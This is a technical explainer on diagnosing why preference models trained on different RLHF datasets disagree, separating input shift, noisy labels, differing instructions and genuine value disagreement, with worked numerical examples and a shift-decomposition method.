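# Telling distribution shift apart from genuine value disagreement between preference datasets

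## Preference datasets, preference models and the ways they can disagree

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response someone preferred. Companies train large language models on these records because most people can pick the better of two answers even when they can't write down what makes an answer good. Several such datasets are public, and they often contradict one another, in that a model trained to predict the choices in one will get many of the choices in another wrong.

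Two preference models trained on different datasets may disagree because one is scoring text unlike its training data, and more data of the right kind will fix this. They may also disagree because the people behind the datasets want different things from a chatbot, in which case more data will only give a more precise picture of the disagreement. Careless labelling and differently worded instructions also make the models disagree, so anyone who wants to merge the datasets or choose between them has to find the cause first.

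### From a choice to a score

A preference dataset is made up of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses. A label records which response an annotator, the person judging, chose. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a pair whose prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response states that physical discipline is not acceptable, the other offers some ways of doing it, and the annotators disagreed about which was better.

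A preference model is a model trained to predict such choices by scoring responses. Many papers call it a reward model, because developers go on to use its scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. It is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a given prompt and response. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

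P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.301), or about 0.77. Training adjusts the scores to give the annotators' choices a high probability. Each pair adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the chosen response. For the pair above, the penalty is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. To test the finished model, researchers set some labelled pairs aside and count how often it scores the annotator's choice higher, compared with 50% for random guessing.

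The formula has no term for the person judging. If 77 of 100 annotators choose A, a difference of 1.2 is correct whether the other 23 were tired, misread the task or hold a different view of pets. Models often fail to learn even this difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with this formula gave about the same margins on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

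The probabilities can be quite accurate on text like the training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared score differences with people's actual choices. For a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, accuracy rose with the score difference almost exactly as the formula predicts. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. These results support relying on the probabilities only for text like the training data and people like the annotators.

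### Seven public datasets

The dataset from that work, HH-RLHF, has two halves. In one, workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuitions.

For HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia gave annotators written guidelines defining every point on every rating scale, had at least three annotators rate each response, and then filtered the results heavily. The team removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Across all stages, about half of the annotations were left out of the published dataset, so anyone studying human disagreement in it needs the raw labels.

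MultiPref, a dataset built by the research institute Ai2, preserves disagreements between annotators. According to Ai2's post *Hybrid preferences*, it contains more than 10,000 pairs, with prompts from a variety of open sources. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the number of annotators as 227, while Zhang and colleagues give it as 189.

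Two further datasets were built to capture differences between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants around the world and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what a good response is. Each participant held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they live. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

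LMArena collects votes from visitors to its public website. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, votes, and then learns the chatbots' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose simple comparison because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people. They also apply the Bradley-Terry formula to whole chatbots, so each gets one score from all its contests. The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

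The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers its labels from Reddit votes instead of asking annotators for them. Early comments on a post collect more votes because more people see them, so if a later comment has a higher score, SHP labels it as the one readers preferred. The documentation warns that scores are public and that a high score attracts more votes, so the result may differ from what readers would choose independently.

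| Dataset | Who labelled | Instruction | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers on MTurk (US-based) and Upwork | Choose the more helpful and honest response; when red-teaming, the more harmful one | Almost entirely Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US-based workers hired through Scale AI | Score each response on five qualities, following detailed definitions | 86% Nvidia's Nemotron models; the rest Mixtral and human writers |
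| MultiPref | Workers on Prolific, half the labels from experts | Choose the better response or a tie; also judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | Language models |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants on Prolific, born in 75 countries | Rate each response from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on quality | 21 language models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choose the preferred response of four | Mostly one model, prompted for "diverse values" |
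| LMArena | Volunteer visitors | Vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", with no grading criteria | Two anonymous models that the platform picks |
| SHP | Reddit users | None | Comments by other Reddit users |

### Input shift and rule shift

Almost everything varies at once between the rows of that table. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, bring some order to this by writing the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

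Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here r_A and r_B stand for the responses themselves, not their scores. The first factor describes which prompts p arise, and the second describes which two responses appear for a given prompt. The third factor, the labelling rule, describes which label y an annotator gives to that pair. It is the probability that a given group of people, under given instructions, prefers one response to the other.

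Two preference datasets can differ in their prompts and responses, in how people label the same pair, or both. The first difference is an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. The second is a rule shift, also known as conditional or concept shift. A preference model learns the labelling rule only from the inputs in its training data. If only the inputs change, a perfect learner would still predict the labels correctly, and any mistakes a real model makes are generalisation errors, meaning wrong predictions about what the people who labelled the training data would have preferred on a new pair. If only the rule changes, a perfect model of the first group will still predict that group's preferences correctly but will mispredict the second group's wherever the two disagree.

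Two preference datasets can contain very different response pairs even when their annotators receive the same instruction. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both asked to start conversations about their values. Movva and colleagues found that paired responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differ in substance, such as whether they give luxury or budget travel advice. They attribute this to how the responses were sampled. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model write several deliberately different answers together.

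An input shift of this kind can also hide a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time, in the standard way, from each of 21 language models. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards what sociologists call survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. A dataset can't show whether annotators would have liked a response they never saw. Two datasets may therefore seem to agree on something their annotators were never asked to judge. Labelling rules can be compared only on shared inputs, meaning kinds of pairs that are reasonably common in both datasets.

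LMArena provides a well-documented example of a rule shift that doesn't involve a second group of people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared within individual visitors' votes. Over 2024, however, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. An analyst will therefore find that the rule changed that year if they keep all four voting options, but not if they keep only the votes for A or B, as people who train preference models commonly do.

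### Four explanations and their remedies

When a model trained on one dataset contradicts the labels in another, there are four explanations to consider, alone or in combination.

| Explanation | What has happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation error | The model mispredicts what its own annotators would have chosen on the new pairs | Label pairs of the missing kind and retrain |
| Unreliable labels | Annotators chose carelessly or nearly at random | Collect more labels per pair; drop or down-weight the weak ones |
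| Different instructions or question format | The two sets of annotators answered different questions | Settle which question matters and relabel under it |
| Value disagreement | The annotators want different things | Decide whose preferences count, or serve groups separately |

Generalisation error is too rarely considered as a cause of disagreement between preference models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same preference model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, and compared its predictions on each pair with and without that pair in the training data. In PRISM, the strongest influence on the model's performance was which chatbot had written each response. The model had learned the style of the chatbots people tended to like, and it did badly on unseen pairs where the annotator had chosen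 a less popular one. This shortcut has nothing to do with anyone's values, and there is no reason to expect it to work on responses from other chatbots.

Different instructions to annotators can also make preference datasets disagree sharply. Bai and colleagues report that preference models trained mainly on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF score far below chance on the harmlessness half, and vice versa. A model that merely lacked relevant knowledge would score close to 50%, so a score well below that means the model's preferences systematically oppose the labels. Both halves come from the same project and from crowdworkers on the same platforms, but the workers answered different questions about different conversations, which can explain the result without assuming that two groups of workers held opposed values.

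Labels may also be unreliable. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. That is poor agreement, but we can't tell from it whether the workers were careless or understood helpfulness differently.

A workable definition of value disagreement is a difference in labels that is stable, persists when the pairs and instructions are identical, and comes from what people care about. The first condition rules out slips and answers that people make up on the spot, and the second rules out input shift and a change of question. The third is the hardest to establish, because labels can differ reliably on identical pairs even when both groups want the truth, for example if one group notices a false claim in a medical answer and the other misses it. Taste is a borderline case. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs by hand and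 found that answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. A lasting wish for short answers is a real preference that a developer may want to respect, but few people would call a disagreement about length a conflict of values.

The norm a developer chooses is a third standard, separate from the preferences of the two groups, and a model can satisfy any one of the three while failing the others. A company may hold that its chatbot should refuse to help with a crime even if most voters reward the chatbot that helps. LMArena voters do tend to vote against refusals, and Movva and colleagues reversed some of those votes before training a model, to make it safer. That may be good policy, but it isn't evidence that the voters mistook their own wishes. Datasets also differ in how far they mix the developer's norm into the labels. HelpSteer2's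 annotators applied Nvidia's written definitions, whereas PRISM's participants applied only their own opinions.

### An invented example

In an invented example, dataset A contains the choices of paid workers whose employer told them to weigh harmlessness, and dataset B contains votes by users of a public platform who received no instructions. A preference model trained on A scores the chosen response higher in 74% of held-out pairs from A and 59% of pairs from B.

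The 15-point gap alone does not show that platform users care less about harm, because different situations can produce the same two numbers.

The model's accuracy may be lower on B only because B's voters agree with each other less often, even if the two datasets' majorities would agree on every pair. Suppose the model identifies the majority's choice in 90% of the pairs in each dataset. If a single worker in A sides with the majority 80% of the time, the model's expected accuracy on A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If a single voter in B sides with the majority about 61% of the time, its expected accuracy on B is about 59%.

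The inputs may instead be unfamiliar to the model. Suppose three eighths of the pairs in B resemble those in A, and the model scores 74% on them, as before. On the other five eighths it scores 50%, which is chance. Its overall accuracy is again 59%, even though no one's preferences differ.

Alternatively, the rule for choosing between responses may have changed. Suppose the model would agree with A's workers on 74% of pairs of every kind, but B's voters reverse those workers' choices on five sixteenths of the pairs. The model's accuracy is then 26% on the reversed pairs and 74% on the rest, which again gives 59% overall. Even then, the reversal might reflect what the voters care about, or it might have happened only because A's workers received an instruction about harmlessness and B's voters did not.

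Gaps of this size also occur within a single dataset. Stanford reports that one model trained on all 18 of SHP's Reddit forums scores 72 to 73% overall but from 65 to 80% on individual forums, even though labels are inferred the same way in all of them.

Equal scores on A and B would not have shown that the two groups agree, either. If the builders of B had thrown out the pairs that divided their voters, as Nvidia did with its most contested samples, the remaining pairs would be easier to predict, and accuracy on B could reach 74% even if the voters reversed the workers' choices on many of those pairs.

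## Measuring how far the labels can be trusted

A preference model that scores 59% on dataset B may be doing badly, or it may be close to the best score B's labels allow. An analyst can find out which by measuring how often B's labellers agree with each other. Finding out why they disagree takes further data, which few preference datasets contain.

### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy a model can reach on a dataset if it picks one winner for each pair of responses. A model would reach it by always picking the response that most people prefer. If people split 75 to 25 over a pair, even that model would contradict a quarter of them.

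To estimate the ceiling, an analyst has a second person label some of the pairs and counts how often the two labels match. Suppose that on every pair a label sides with the majority of its population with the same probability, q. Two people agree when both side with the majority or both oppose it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

In the invented example, two of A's workers agree on 68% of pairs, which gives q = 0.80, and two of B's voters agree on 62.5%, which gives q = 0.75. The ceilings are therefore 80% for A and 75% for B.

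Now let m be the share of pairs on which the model names the majority's choice. The model matches a label if both side with the majority or both oppose it, so

accuracy = m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

An accuracy of 74% on A gives m = 0.90, and 59% on B gives m = 0.68. If the model had matched B's majority as often as A's, it would have scored 70% on B. The more divided labels in B therefore explain 4 of the 15 points between the two scores, and something else explains the other 11. These agreement rates also show that B's voters are not divided enough for a model that matches 90% of their majorities to score as low as 59%. Voters that divided would agree with each other on only about 52% of pairs.

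The weak point is the assumption that q is the same on every pair. Suppose instead that B's voters are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two voters still agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625), but the ceiling falls from 75% to 62.5% because no model can be expected to score above 50% on the evenly split pairs. A score of 59% would then mean that the model picks the winner in 86% of the unanimous pairs, which is close to its 90% on A.

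The formula with the same q for every pair gives the highest ceiling compatible with a given agreement rate, and the lowest is the agreement rate itself. B's ceiling could therefore lie anywhere from 62.5% to 75%. A third label per pair doesn't narrow the range, because the two-label agreement rate already determines how often three people will be unanimous. A fourth label does help, but an analyst would need a few thousand pairs with four labels each to distinguish the two extremes. Four of B's voters would be unanimous on 32% of pairs if q were the same for every pair, and on 34% if the voters were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. When q varies, m also becomes harder to interpret, since a model may do well on clear pairs and badly on close ones.

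### What a 60/40 split can mean

The ceiling depends on how divided the labels are, whatever the reason for the division. If 60% of annotators choose response X over response Y, at least three quite different populations could produce that split.

| Population | Two people agree | One person, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing X 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| 60% firmly prefer X and 40% firmly prefer Y | 52% | 100% |
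| 20% firmly prefer X; 80% have no preference but must choose, and pick at random | 52% | 60% |

Each population calls for a different approach from the developer. If everyone wavers, collecting more labels will reveal the weak preference they share. If there are two firm camps, averaging the labels overrides 40% of people. If most people have no preference, either response will satisfy nearly everyone.

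Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices from unnamed people can't tell such populations apart. They count an answer as +1 for X, −1 for Y and 0 for no preference, and describe each pair with three quantities:

- μ, the average answer across the population, which is 0.2 for a 60/40 split;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which is how much people's own long-run averages vary from person to person (their variance);
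- α, the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

Everyone in the wavering population has the same long-run average, so τ is 0. In the population with two firm camps, τ is 0.96. When 80% of people are indifferent, τ is 0.16 and α is 0.8.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal μ but nothing about α and τ beyond the limits α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². The limits exist because a person who has no preference half of the time can't have a long-run average above 0.5 or below −0.5. For every combination of α and τ within the limits, they construct a population that produces exactly the observed split. Any test to distinguish two populations with the same split will therefore be wrong at least half of the time for one of them, however many labels it uses.

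The strength of a preference is similarly ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that people's choices can be noisier on some prompts than on others. Under this formula, an analyst can infer only the ratio of preference strength to noise from choice shares. A score difference of 0.4 with a noise level of 1 gives a 60/40 split, and so does a difference of 4 with a noise level of 10. A small margin could therefore mean that people care little about the choice, or that they care a lot but judge it erratically.

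### What repeats, ties and third options add

Showing some annotators the same pair again provides part of the missing information. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ/2 equals the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. This difference is 0% (48% − 48%) for the wavering population, 48% (48% − 0%) for the two firm camps, and 8% (48% − 40%) for the mostly indifferent population.

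Repeats alone won't reveal indifference. If half of the population chooses X 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 40% of the time, the overall split is again 60/40, and a person asked twice gives the same answer 60% of the time, as in the population where 80% have no preference. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two populations, since 80% of people would press it in one and nobody would in the other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and the button together recover all three quantities, while either alone leaves one unknown.

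The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes disagreement look more persistent than it is. The proof also assumes that people without a preference choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response, forced choices will also give a misleading μ.

For a single pair, the theorem guarantees the right diagnosis 95% of the time after about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 single labels, provided the cut-offs are at least 0.1 away from the true τ and α. These are worst-case figures, so fewer may be enough. The team tested the method only on synthetic data, with 512 single labels and up to 64 repeats per pair, and found that using repeats and abstentions together reliably picked the right remedy. An analyst comparing two datasets can instead estimate the average persistent disagreement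 across many pairs, which takes far fewer labels per pair.

Offering a third response can also help show how tastes vary across a population. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove that one choice between two responses per person is not enough to show this, even with infinitely many people. For example, if half the population likes long answers and half likes short ones, equally strongly, every pair will split 50/50, just as if nobody cared about length.

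Suppose each person now chooses among a short, a medium and a long answer. When comparing two neighbouring lengths, people who prefer long answers pick the longer one 88% of the time, and people who prefer short answers pick the shorter one just as often. In the three-way choice, only 12% of people would pick the medium answer, against 33% if nobody cared about length. The proof that this works in general assumes that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes don't affect which responses they see.

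Chidambaram and colleagues tried this on simulated people who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. They used an algorithm that sorts people into groups while training a model for each group. With two options to choose from, its models predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities 52% and 55% of the time. With three options, they reached 58% for both. Models given the true personalities and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%. A third option therefore helps in practice, but much less than the theorem might suggest.

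One choice per person also can't show whether tastes vary between people or within each person. People who like long answers on some days and short ones on others would produce the same three-way shares as two groups with fixed tastes, so the analyst still needs several answers from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied choices between two responses will reveal an individual's tastes, but the number required grows with the number of features that matter.

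Response times may be an easier way to tell whether a split in the labels reflects firm disagreement or indecision. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person chooses once the evidence they have accumulated crosses a threshold. Clear preferences lead to fast choices in this model, so two firm camps should answer faster than people who waver, even if the labels split 60/40 in both cases.

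Another approach is to ask which responses are acceptable instead of which one is best. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. A majority accepted more than one response on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). The responses in one of the three positions won only 14 prompts outright but had majority approval on 73.

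The study presents this as a sign of several valid cultural viewpoints. For example, participants could accept either 1957 or 1963 as the date of Malaysia's independence, depending on whether they meant the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later. But the headline figure is weak evidence for this interpretation. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had done so at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted more than one response on about 80% of prompts. The result does suggest that many forced choices are between two answers people would find acceptable.

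### What annotators disagree about

Public datasets with several labels per pair are enough to show how common disagreement is. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them called it a tie or expressed only slight preferences. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref were disputed, as were 24% in HelpSteer2, where the researchers inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores and restored the samples Nvidia had removed. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

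These rates are hard to compare because the share of disputed pairs grows with the number of people asked. In the invented dataset A, two labels clash on 32% of pairs, and four would clash on 59%. Cohen's kappa is a better measure. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. Plain kappa would be 0.36 for A and 0.25 for the invented dataset B, so real annotators seem to be about as divided as the invented ones.

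The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
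| Refusals (four separate causes) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Style or an unclear prompt played a part in over 75% of disagreements between annotators, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Many of the examples are mundane. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either response in each case.

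The percentages are rough. With samples of this size, each could be off by about ten points, and when three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. A more serious limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes from the text. A reader can see that one response is seven times as long as the other and that people might well disagree about it, but not whether an annotator cares about length or would choose the shorter response again next week. The percentages therefore describe what there was to disagree about, but don't measure how much of the disagreement would persist.

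### The same person, asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people's preferences persist. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

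Participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but is small enough to be due to chance. The research team still tested its models only on the "much better" judgements because it considered the others too unstable.

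Participants failed to repeat their choice 32% of the time, but that figure counts moves to the scale's middle option, "about the same", as well as reversals. Even so, 68% is low, given that the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially. Each participant judged different pairs, so there is no measure of how often people disagreed with each other. Without one, we can't subtract people's inconsistency with themselves to estimate how much disagreement persists.

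In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same policy question at different times, gave almost unrelated answers. Such answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People with a constructed preference do weigh the options, but only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can change their answer. For instance, people judge a treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die.

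Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to preference data in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method for training a chatbot with a preference model's scores.) The researchers argue that developers should establish whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

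Their first evidence comes from PRISM, where some participants happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers hand-sorted 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as careless or confused scoring, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this case as a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

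The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on what the prompts were about. In 18 of the 44 cases, the prompt was a greeting, thanks or something similar, and the researchers classed all of these as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, and there were none among the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative and practical tasks. The researchers also matched cases only on the prompt, the response and the chatbot, so something earlier in the conversation may have given a participant reason to score the same "You're welcome" differently.

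The paper also does not give a firm estimate of how common inconsistency is. The main text reports a gap of at least 15 points in 20% of similar PRISM pairs, but a robustness check in the appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold.

The second set of evidence is about wording and uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the prompts at different levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request that used different technical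 terms.

The three pairs behaved quite differently.

| Request | Average rating, by wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Raters as a group found one wording of the reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the other. The version rated more harmful was a request to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, so raters may have noticed a real difference that the researchers judged irrelevant. The security prompts are better evidence of unstable ratings, because their averages are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of people rated them very differently. Hardly anyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmful, which left little room for inconsistency.

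Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters per prompt. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, even though the filters are alternatives.

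The researchers measured consistency by how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random selections of that person's ratings. Raters didn't judge the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to range from harmless to harmful, so a careful rater who gives low scores to mild privacy questions and high scores to dangerous ones could look inconsistent, while someone who rates every privacy question as harmful would look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. A developer who filtered raters this way might remove good judgement along with noise, and would make the labels stricter.

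### Taste or unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to taste, and Li and colleagues treat it as a sign of differing perspectives that developers should preserve. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers can't know this without first checking whether people would give the same answers again. The two sides mostly studied different cases. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs on which different people disagreed, and never asked anyone twice. The PRISM analysis covered cases in which one person had been inconsistent, many of them greetings, which are not relevant to chatbot policy. We can't tell from either sample what share of disagreement in a typical dataset is persistent.

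Ghafouri and colleagues have the better argument about the order of work, because Saravanan and colleagues show that no analysis of single forced choices can establish that a disagreement is stable. A claim about taste therefore needs repeated answers. But the evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues doesn't show that most labels are worthless. The PluriHarms data already excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters gave ratings within 15 points of each other on 71% of the equivalent comparisons.

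Annotators can also have a real preference and still label inconsistently. A person who mildly prefers short answers may choose the shorter one 60% of the time, and will then often contradict an earlier choice, but averaging many such labels will reveal the preference. Two groups of inconsistent annotators can even differ reliably from each other. If A's workers each chose the cautious response 60% of the time and B's voters each chose it 40% of the time, the two majorities would be opposed on every such pair.

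To check whether annotators' labels are stable, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. That is enough to estimate a dataset's overall self-agreement to within about 4 percentage points, but not to judge individual annotators, because with 20 repeats a person's rate could easily be off by 20 points.

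When comparing two datasets, repeat labels are most useful on shared inputs that both groups label, with a "no preference" option for everyone. Suppose B's voters, who agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs, also agreed with their own earlier answers on 62.5%. Then they would have no persistent disagreement, and more labels would reveal any preference they share. If they agreed with their earlier answers on 90%, most of their disagreement would be stable, and more labels wouldn't remove it. Even stable disagreement might not be about values, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also answer consistently.

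## Separating unfamiliar inputs from a changed labelling rule

In the invented example, the more divided labels in dataset B explain about 4 points of the 15-point gap between the model's two scores. The rest could come from an input shift, meaning that B contains pairs unlike those in A, or from a rule shift, meaning that B's voters label the same pairs differently. An analyst can compare the two rules only on shared inputs, and two preference datasets seldom contain exactly the same pair. The analyst can instead weight every pair by how easily it could have come from either dataset.

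Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use such weights to split the rise in a model's error from one dataset to another into three terms, two for changed inputs and one for a changed labelling rule. They tested the method on census records and satellite photographs, but it applies to any model whose error is an average over individual cases.

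### Weighting the pairs

The analyst first trains a classifier to guess which dataset a pair came from. The classifier sees the prompt and both responses but not the label. The analyst should also shuffle the two responses, because many datasets store the winner first, which would reveal the label. With equal numbers of pairs from A and B, the classifier's output for a pair x estimates

π(x) = p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x))

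where p_A(x) and p_B(x) measure how common such pairs are in A and in B. Each pair from A then gets the weight π(x), and each pair from B gets the weight 1 − π(x). Multiplying either dataset's density by its weights gives the same result, proportional to

p_A(x) × p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x))

This is the density of the shared inputs. It is high for kinds of pairs that are common in both datasets and close to zero for kinds that are rare in either.

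Suppose requests for recipes are equally common in A and B. The classifier then does no better than chance on them, so π is 0.5 and every such pair has a weight of 0.5. Attempts to provoke the chatbot are 49 times as common in A, so π is 0.02. Each attempt in A has a weight of 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the weight of a recipe request. Each attempt in B has a weight of 0.98, which equals the combined weight of the 49 corresponding attempts in A (49 × 0.02). Attempts to provoke the chatbot therefore have the same small total weight in both datasets.

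If A is nine times as large as B, π for a recipe request is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Cai and colleagues give a correction for unequal sizes, but an analyst with enough data can draw equal samples instead. The shared inputs can also be defined in other ways, such as by the smaller of the two densities, and Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on the choice.

### Three terms

Let R_A(x) be the probability that the preference model contradicts a label from A's workers on pair x, and R_B(x) the same for B's voters. The analyst needs four averages, all from pairs the model didn't see in training. In the invented example they are:

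| Pairs | Labels | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| All of A | A's workers | 26% |
| Shared inputs | A's workers | 29% |
| Shared inputs | B's voters | 38% |
| All of B | B's voters | 41% |

The second figure is a weighted average over A's pairs, and the third is a weighted average over B's. Writing avg_A, avg_B and avg_S for averages over A, B and the shared inputs, the decomposition is

avg_B(R_B) − avg_A(R_A) = [avg_S(R_A) − avg_A(R_A)] + [avg_S(R_B) − avg_S(R_A)] + [avg_B(R_B) − avg_S(R_B)]

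or 15 = 3 + 9 + 3.

The first 3 points arise because the shared inputs are harder than A as a whole, even with A's labels. The next 9 points are the rule-shift term, since only the labels change between the second and third rows. The last 3 points arise because the model does worse on pairs typical of B and rare in A.

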